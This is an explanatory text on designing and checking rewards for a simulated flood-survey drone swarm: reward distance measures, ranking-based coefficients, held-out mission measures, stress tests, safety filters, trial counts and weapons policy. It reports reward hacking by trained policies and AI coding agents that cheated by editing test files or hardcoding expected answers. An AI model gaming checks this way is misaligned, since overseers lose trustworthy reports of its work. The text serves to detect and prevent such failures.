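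Language models can now run the whole loop of writing a reward, training on it and revising it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots. It tested 30 design choices, many of them from published methods, and found that only four clearly helped. One of the systems, CARD, stores runs from earlier rounds. Before training on a new reward, it checks that the reward scores the successful runs above the failed ones. This is an automatic preference check, much like the one Wang and colleagues used for their radio drones. It can only find faults that show up in the stored runs. If the swarm either clustered over the flood or never arrived in every stored run, the check could not show that the reward scores clustering above surveying.

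### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The repaired flood reward is slow to compute because it needs a simulated camera and radio link, so an engineer may want to know how much a faster reward differs from it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards without training a policy on either.

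The calculation first puts each reward into a standard form. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives it as

$$C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r(s', A, S') - r(s, A, S') - \gamma r(S, A, S')\right]$$

The lowercase letters stand for a particular state, action and next state, and the capitals stand for random ones drawn from distributions the engineer chooses. The averages cancel any potential-based shaping added to the reward, so the shaped and unshaped versions have the same standard form.

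The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over randomly drawn moves and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards have a distance of 0 if they always rise and fall together in proportion, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed. Gleave and colleagues proved that this distance sets an upper limit on how much return a policy can lose when it is optimal for one reward but the engineer judges it by the other. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments.

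The result depends heavily on which states the engineer samples. Suppose the reference reward is 1 for each second over new ground and 0 otherwise, and the other increases with closeness to the centre. Both depend only on the state the drone moves into. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the standard form of such a reward is the reward minus a constant, so only the ordinary correlation between the two rewards matters. The table shows results for samples of up to three states in equal proportions: the launch point, new ground 67 m from the centre, and the centre itself after a drone has photographed it.

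| States sampled | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Launch point and new ground | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All three | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| New ground and photographed centre | −1.00 | 1.00 |

An engineer who sampled only the journey and the start of the survey would conclude that the rewards were equivalent. They disagree when drones hover over ground already surveyed, where a swarm trained on closeness would spend most of its time. EPIC also samples the states before and after a move independently, so it may compare the rewards on jumps that no drone could make in one second.

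A more basic limit is that EPIC needs a reference reward, which may itself be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the rewards supplied with one benchmark were easy to exploit. Nine of 67 policies trained on a simulated humanoid's walking and crawling tasks earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned a comparable reward, which showed that the fault lay in the reward and not in the training. Any reward close to that reference would have had a low EPIC distance and the same fault.

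### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a measure for designers who have no reference reward. EPIC and a successor by Wulfe and colleagues both need one, while the trajectory alignment coefficient needs a person to rank some flights. It takes every pair the person compared and counts how often the reward agrees:

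$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward and in the person's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

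The four flood flights form six pairs. The first reward ranks three of them as the operator does, with the survey and the cluster above idling and the cluster above the crash. It ranks the other three wrongly, so its coefficient is $(3 - 3)/6 = 0$. The coefficient also depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.999, the survey scores about 87 and the crash 77, because the points lost on the flight home come late and count for less. This corrects one more pair and raises the coefficient to 0.33. The repaired reward has a coefficient of 1.

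To test risk tolerance, the list of flights has to include some where a crash is possible but not certain. Without them, a dangerous reward can still have a coefficient of 1. Suppose the engineer sets the crash penalty at 200 instead of 9,900. The four flights stay in the right order, so the coefficient is still 1. The engineer then adds a survey in which each drone has a 5% chance of crashing before it takes a picture. The operator, who accepts at most 1%, would rank this survey below idling. The reward gives it 85 points, more than idling or clustering, and the coefficient falls to 0.6.

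The coefficient also counts every pair equally. Ranking a crash above a survey lowers it by as much as swapping two surveys that the operator finds almost equally good, so an engineer should check which pairs the reward function misranks as well as the coefficient itself.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in endless tasks, provided the flights in each pair start from the same distribution of states. They recommend ranking flights that differ widely in behaviour. In the hungry-and-thirsty grid, coefficients computed from 12 varied examples correlated highly with those computed from 1,200, but a swarm flying over a flood can go wrong in many more ways than an agent in that grid.

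Eleven people who work with reinforcement learning tested the coefficient. They saw two ready-made rewards for the grid and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they had only the rewards, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but not how well it works with the rankings a real operator would give.

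A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights themselves for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips. All the participants could see the return their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload.

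The difference is barely statistically significant, and the groups are tiny. One success and four complete failures would produce the average of 20% and its standard error of 20 percentage points. The work also remained slow, with an average of 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without. The paper therefore trains software to find a reward that maximises a smoothed version of the coefficient.

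Neither study involved a swarm. Ranking swarm flights is harder than ranking landings because a viewer would have to follow eight drones at once. An operator could more easily rank one-page summaries, each with a map of the ground delivered by minute 15, the number of drones lost and the number of low passes over people.

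## Checking the trained swarm in simulation and in flight

Engineers should keep using the same one-page flight summaries once training starts. A reward can pass every check on paper and still produce a poor swarm, because the learning may fail or the simulator may leave something out. To find those faults, engineers need to fly the policy, first in simulation, and measure how well the swarm does what the operator asked for.

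### Mission measures that training never uses

A held-out mission measure is not part of the reward, so the policy can learn to raise it only by performing the mission or by doing something else that happens to score well on it. Engineers should report the measure alongside the reward throughout training. If the reward rises while the measure stays flat or falls, the reward may have diverged from mission intent.

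Suppose an engineer trains the flood drones on distance alone, saves the policy every four hours and flies each saved policy 200 times. In each flight, all eight drones behave the same way, either staying near the launch point, circling the zone or hovering near its centre. Early in training, they stay near the launch point in most flights, and by the end they hover near the centre in every flight. The scores below are averages of the scores already calculated for those three behaviours.

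| Hours of training | Average score per drone | Share of the zone delivered | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1,800,000 | 0% | No |
| 8 | −630,000 | 75% | No |
| 12 | −240,000 | 100% | No |
| 16 | −228,000 | 67% | Yes |
| 20 | −216,000 | 35% | Yes |
| 24 | −204,000 | 2% | Yes |

The alarm here goes off when the score has risen since the last saved policy but the share delivered has not. The exception is when the share stays at 100%, because it can't rise further and a small rise in score may just reflect a quicker approach.

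At hour 16, a third of the flights end in a cluster. Averaging over 200 test flights gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With ten flights, it would be about 15 points, and the engineer could mistake the start of the decline for bad luck.

*EvalStop* automates a similar rule for training language models on shared computers. It stops a training job after a set number of consecutive falls in an evaluation score and keeps the best version so far. If two falls were enough, the rule would stop the flood training at hour 20 and return the policy from hour 12. In tests on simulated jobs in a simulated computing cluster, it caught 99% of reward hacking cases, and 98% of its detections were correct. These figures depend on how closely the modelled scores resemble real ones. The rule would not stop drone training when a mission measure stays flat at 60%, and it might have stopped training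 the wildfire drones of Chandra and Ng during an early dip from which they recovered.

When an engineer uses the mission measure to choose a policy, it is no longer a fully independent test of that policy. The lead of the best of twenty saved policies is usually partly due to luck, so the engineer should test the chosen policy on new flights and report only that result.

A held-out measure doesn't catch everything either. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI coding agents programming problems on which they could cheat, for instance by editing the test files or writing in the expected answers. Held-out tests improved the detection of cheating very little, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Programming is very different from flying, but the flood measure could have a similar weakness. If it counts a picture as delivered when the file arrives,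 it will include pictures that show only fog. Somebody should look at a sample of the pictures and watch a sample of the flights.

### Scenarios in which the score and the mission disagree

A policy may do well in the standard flood scenario simply because the flying that earns a high score there also accomplishes the mission. The engineer can test whether the policy follows the score or the operator's intent by changing the scenario so that the two would lead to visibly different flying.

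| Change to the flood mission | What the operator wants | What the distance score favours | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty zone: a helicopter crew has taken everyone off, and the coordinator cancels the flight at minute 2 | Turn round and fly home | Carry on and hover | Seconds until the last drone turns |
| Moved target: the streets that matter are now 300 m downstream | Photograph those streets | Stay at the old centre | Share of the new streets delivered |
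| Failed radio: no picture can leave the zone | Photograph the zone and carry the pictures home | Stay over the zone | Share delivered by minute 15 |
| Lost drone: one of the eight comes down on the way | The other seven cover its share | No change | Share delivered by minute 15 |

They differ most in the cancelled flight. At minute 2 each drone is 800 m from the centre. A drone that obeys the order and waits at the launch point loses about 1.49 million points by minute 15, while one that ignores it and hovers over the empty zone loses about 36,000.

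When the radio fails, a swarm that stays over the zone delivers no pictures. Testing the swarm this way is fair because the drones can still complete the mission by flying back. A drone enters the zone after 190 seconds, photographs its share in 40 and needs at most 210 to return, so the coordinator could have every picture about seven and a half minutes after launch.

A scenario tests the reward only if the drones' observations include what has changed, such as a cancelled order or a dead radio. The engineer should also fly a hand-written planner through the same scenarios, with suitable rules for each change. If the planner fails too, the task may be impossible.

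Faults can also occur together. The four changes above make six pairs, and simulating each change and each pair 200 times would take under seven hours at the speed of Batra and colleagues' simulator, not counting the camera and radio models. If an engineer then trains the swarm on the scenarios it failed, the next test needs new ones. Moving the streets 300 m upstream would be a start, though a swarm could pass that test by learning only to expect moves along the river.

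### Stress-testing the evaluator

The engineer can also make changes that don't affect the mission and check whether the score changes. If a policy earns its score by doing the work, the score should change little. A large change suggests that the policy depends on a quirk of the scoring. Researchers proposed a method for this in 2025, called evaluator stress tests. The tests make controlled changes to things such as formatting in a language model's answer or physics errors in a simulator, check that each change leaves the meaning of the task intact, and measure how the score responds.

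In the flood example, the engineer could move the simulator's scoring point, from which it measures distance, 50 m east without telling the drones. The zone, the people and the pictures would stay the same. Drones hovering 5 m from the true centre would then be about 50 m from the scoring point, ten times as far, while the average distance for drones circling the zone would rise only from 57.5 m to about 73 m. A sharp increase therefore shows that the drones are clustered near the centre.

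The same test would also miss drones that stop on the survey circles and hover there. On average, they respond exactly as the circling drones do, yet they cover at most 8% of the zone. The mission measure reveals this failure immediately, so a stress test is most useful where that measure is impractical to compute for every flight.

The researchers tested the detector on 15 reinforcement learning environments with five learning algorithms, and compared its results with expert labels on 2,156 episodes. The experts judged that 21.3% of the episodes involved reward hacking. The detector caught 81.7% of these, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged did involve hacking. In 1,000 flights with the same proportions, 213 would involve hacking. The detector would catch 174 of them, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. That is accurate enough for choosing which flights a person should watch, but not for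 approving a swarm for take-off.

Reward hacking usually began gradually, but in 24% of cases it set in within 10 to 20 episodes, and in 9% it was intermittent. An engineer who saves a policy every four hours could miss intermittent hacking altogether.

The results come mainly from Atari games and simulated robots, with some purpose-built tasks. The detector can use signs of coordination in tasks with several agents, but the researchers report no result for a drone swarm. They also found that the disturbances have to be redesigned for each field, while tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward carried over directly from reinforcement learning to language models. Anyone applying the method to a swarm would have to work out which changes are harmless to a survey or relay mission and state the true objective clearly.

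### Searching for rare failures

Random test flights seldom produce unlikely combinations of conditions. Suppose the flood swarm fails only when a battery fault (1 flight in 100), a strong gust (1 in 50) and a large position error (1 in 200) occur together, and that the three are independent. They would then coincide in one flight in a million on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, an engineer would have to simulate about three million flights, which would take Batra and colleagues' simulator more than a year.

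Adaptive stress testing searches for such combinations instead of waiting for them. Researchers developed it for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A second piece of learning software controls the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and radio dropouts, while the policy under test stays fixed. At the end of each simulated flight, the searcher receives a score such as

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) - \beta m$$

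Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance the searcher chose at step $t$, $m$ measures how far the flight was from failing and is zero if the swarm fails, and $\beta$ is a large weight. The first term gives likely disturbances a higher score than unlikely ones. The combination of battery fault, gust and position error has a log probability of about −13.8, and a single gust with a chance of 1 in 10 million has −16.1. If both make the swarm fail, the combination scores higher, and it is also the failure the engineer should fix first.

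The search depends on partial failures. If a battery fault alone lowers the delivered share from 100% to 80%, and adding a gust lowers it to 60%, the drops show that the search is getting closer. If the share stays at 100% until all three coincide, $m$ gives no guidance and the search is little better than chance. An untrained drone has the same difficulty when its only reward is for pictures taken 2 km away.

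The search for failures also has a reward function, which can diverge from mission intent just as the swarm's can. If $m$ measures only how close the drones came to colliding, the search will look only for collisions. However long it ran, it could fail to report that eight drones hovering safely over the centre never surveyed anything. For the flood, the engineer should define failure as less than 95% of the zone delivered by minute 15, a low pass over people, or a lost drone, and run a separate search for each.

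An engineer can also search for conditions in which the learned policy fails and the hand-written planner succeeds. The planner's success shows that the mission was possible under those conditions. But the search may miss failures, so finding none does not prove that none exist. The probability of one failure it finds is also not the overall failure rate, because other combinations of conditions may cause the swarm to fail too.

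### Filters that override unsafe commands

Many designers put a safety filter between the policy and the autopilot, whatever the tests find. The filter checks every command before the drone carries it out, whereas constrained training limits the harm a policy does on average.

A common kind uses a control barrier function, $h$, a number that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows a command only if

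$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

For two drones, let $h$ be the distance between them, $s$, minus the smallest permitted distance, $D$. The condition then limits their closing speed to $\alpha(s - D)$. At every control step, the filter works as follows:

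1. The policy proposes a velocity for each drone.
2. The filter calculates the distance between the drones and the speed at which the proposed velocities would bring them together.
3. If that speed is within the limit, both commands pass unchanged.
4. If it is too high, the filter takes half the excess off each drone's speed towards the other. This is the smallest total change, measured by adding the squares of the two corrections, and it leaves sideways movement alone.
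5. The autopilots carry out the commands, and the process starts again from the new positions.

Suppose two flood drones fly straight at each other at 10 m/s each, with $D$ at 5 m and $\alpha$ at 0.25 per second.

| Distance apart | Highest closing speed allowed | Speed of each drone |
|---|---|---|
| 105 m | 25 m/s | 10 m/s, unchanged |
| 85 m | 20 m/s | 10 m/s, at the limit |
| 45 m | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
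| 9 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The distance shrinks towards 5 m but never falls below it, provided the drones can brake as hard as the filter requires. With these settings, each never has to brake harder than 2.5 m/s². If the engineer raised $\alpha$ to 1 to avoid slowing the drones so early, braking would start only when they were 25 m apart, but each would then have to brake at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity, which is too much to expect of a survey drone.

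The guarantee also relies on accurate positions. If each drone's estimate can be wrong by 2 m, a measured gap of 5 m may be as little as 1 m, so $D$ has to include a margin for error. Two drones that meet exactly head-on also stop facing each other, like those under Wu and colleagues' filter, and stay there until something moves one of them sideways.

A geofence applies the same idea to a boundary. If $h$ is the distance to the fence, a drone flying outwards at 10 m/s starts to slow 40 m before reaching it. Simpler geofences make a drone stop or return once it crosses the line. The ban on low flight over people can also be treated as a boundary, for example a minimum height of 30 m over any occupied area. The filter then needs data on which areas are occupied.

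None of this ensures that the swarm carries out its mission. Even with a perfect filter that keeps the drones at least 5 m apart, all eight flood drones could hover on a circle 6.6 m from the centre and cover less than 3% of the zone. A filter can also block the mission. For example, if the fence has a radius of 200 m and the streets that matter are now 300 m downstream, it will stop a swarm that has correctly followed the water.

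A filter can also hide a bad policy, because a swarm that would collide every minute without it records no collisions as long as the filter works. Engineers should count the filter's interventions and fly the policy in simulation with the filter off. They should measure mission performance with the filter on, since a drone that keeps braking for its neighbours may not finish its survey.

### Watching the mission in flight

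The same comparison of score and mission also works during a real flight. The coordinator's computer records which pictures have arrived, so it can keep a running total of the ground delivered. In the flood, the drones enter the zone at second 190 and should have delivered nearly all of it by about second 250. A simple rule would alert the operator if the drones are in the zone, the total is below 100% and it has not risen for 30 seconds.

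If the drones cluster over the centre, the total stops at about 2% soon after they arrive, and the alert comes at about second 230. That leaves 670 seconds to give each drone its own sector. An alarm on distance or collisions would not go off, because the drones are close to the centre and well apart from each other.

The coordinator cannot correct a swarm that has lost its link, so the rule for lost contact needs flight testing as much as the learned policy does. Engineers can test the rule by switching off the radio.

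### How many flights are enough

Flight trials test everything the simulator leaves out, but a short run without failures proves little. Suppose a swarm fails on a fraction $p$ of its flights, independently each time. The chance of $n$ flights without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the run leaves plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

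Thirty flights without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The flood operator, who will accept at most a 1% chance of losing a drone, needs about 300 flights by one drone without a failure, and more if any fail.

| Failures observed | Flights needed to show a rate below 1% | Flights needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
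| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

At 15 minutes each, 300 flights take 75 hours in the air. For the mission as a whole, each swarm flight counts once, because the eight drones share a policy, the weather and often a radio channel, and a problem with any of these can affect all eight at once. Counting each drone separately, so that 38 swarm flights make 304 drone flights, may be reasonable for faults that affect only one aircraft, such as a loose propeller.

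The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Three hundred flights in calm weather don't show how often the swarm would fail in a storm. If the engineer instead divides 300 flights equally among ten kinds of weather, each kind has 30 flights and a bound of about 10%. The bound also applies only to the type of failure counted, so 300 flights without a collision don't show how often the survey fails.

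Retesting also weakens the result. A swarm with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. If a team tests 14 retrained versions, each with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The team should decide the number of flights in advance, restart the count after any change to the policy, and report the versions that failed.

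Simulation can supply far more flights than real testing. Ten thousand simulated flights without a failure put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but only in the simulator. Checking that the simulator is accurate enough to trust requires comparing the delivered pictures, filter interventions and near misses in simulated and real flights.

### What the rules on weapons require

The most detailed official language on matching a machine's behaviour to its operator's intent comes from weapons policy, which doesn't cover the flood swarm. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, excludes unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed survey or relay swarm even when soldiers fly it.

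For weapon systems, the directive requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests, both during development and under operational conditions. Together with training and doctrine, these must give "sufficient confidence" that the system functions as anticipated against an adaptive adversary and completes engagements within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions." If the system cannot meet those constraints, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

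This comes close to requiring a test of whether behaviour matches intent, but the sentence ties intent to time, place and constraints and doesn't mention the operation's purpose. By analogy, a tester who checked only area and deadline would pass the hovering flood swarm, which keeps to both. The directive's general principles go further and require that systems fulfil their intended functions, and that the department be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

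The policy section sets no failure rate or number of test flights. It leaves the standards to officials and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that "provide sufficient confidence" replaced the previous version's "ensure", which he called a softer requirement. No number of flights can ensure anything, so the new requirement is more testable, but only if somebody states the failure rate and the level of confidence.

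The directive also requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, and monitoring for changes in its design or surroundings that make more testing necessary. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions or environment take it outside what officials approved. A retrained policy could fall under either rule, depending on how much its behaviour changes.

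The current directive may soon be out of date. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. The new directive was still not public in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that draws on the Washington Post.

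International rules are less developed. On 5 September 2026, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful, agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to international law. *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, from the Swiss news site Watson, reported at the time that the text had not been published, so the early accounts of its contents come from people who followed the talks.

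*Rolling text* (2025), an official draft from the previous December by the group of government experts that negotiated the text (GGE on LAWS), gives an idea of the scope. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A swarm with no weapon would not fit that description, although negotiators changed the text before adopting it.

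Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with international law and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment. The negotiators removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, since it campaigns for a binding treaty, but the Washington Post's anonymous sources, according to Segye Ilbo, also said that a requirement for predictable and reliable operation had disappeared.

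Those deletions removed the words closest to reward design. Choosing a reward is part of design and development, and held-out measures and repeated flights test whether a system is predictable and reliable. A state could still argue that commanders cannot exercise judgment over a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. But according to the available accounts, the text does not explicitly require anyone to test whether a system does what its operator intends.

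Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that when the subject came up again in Geneva in November, the convention's review conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the development and use of others.
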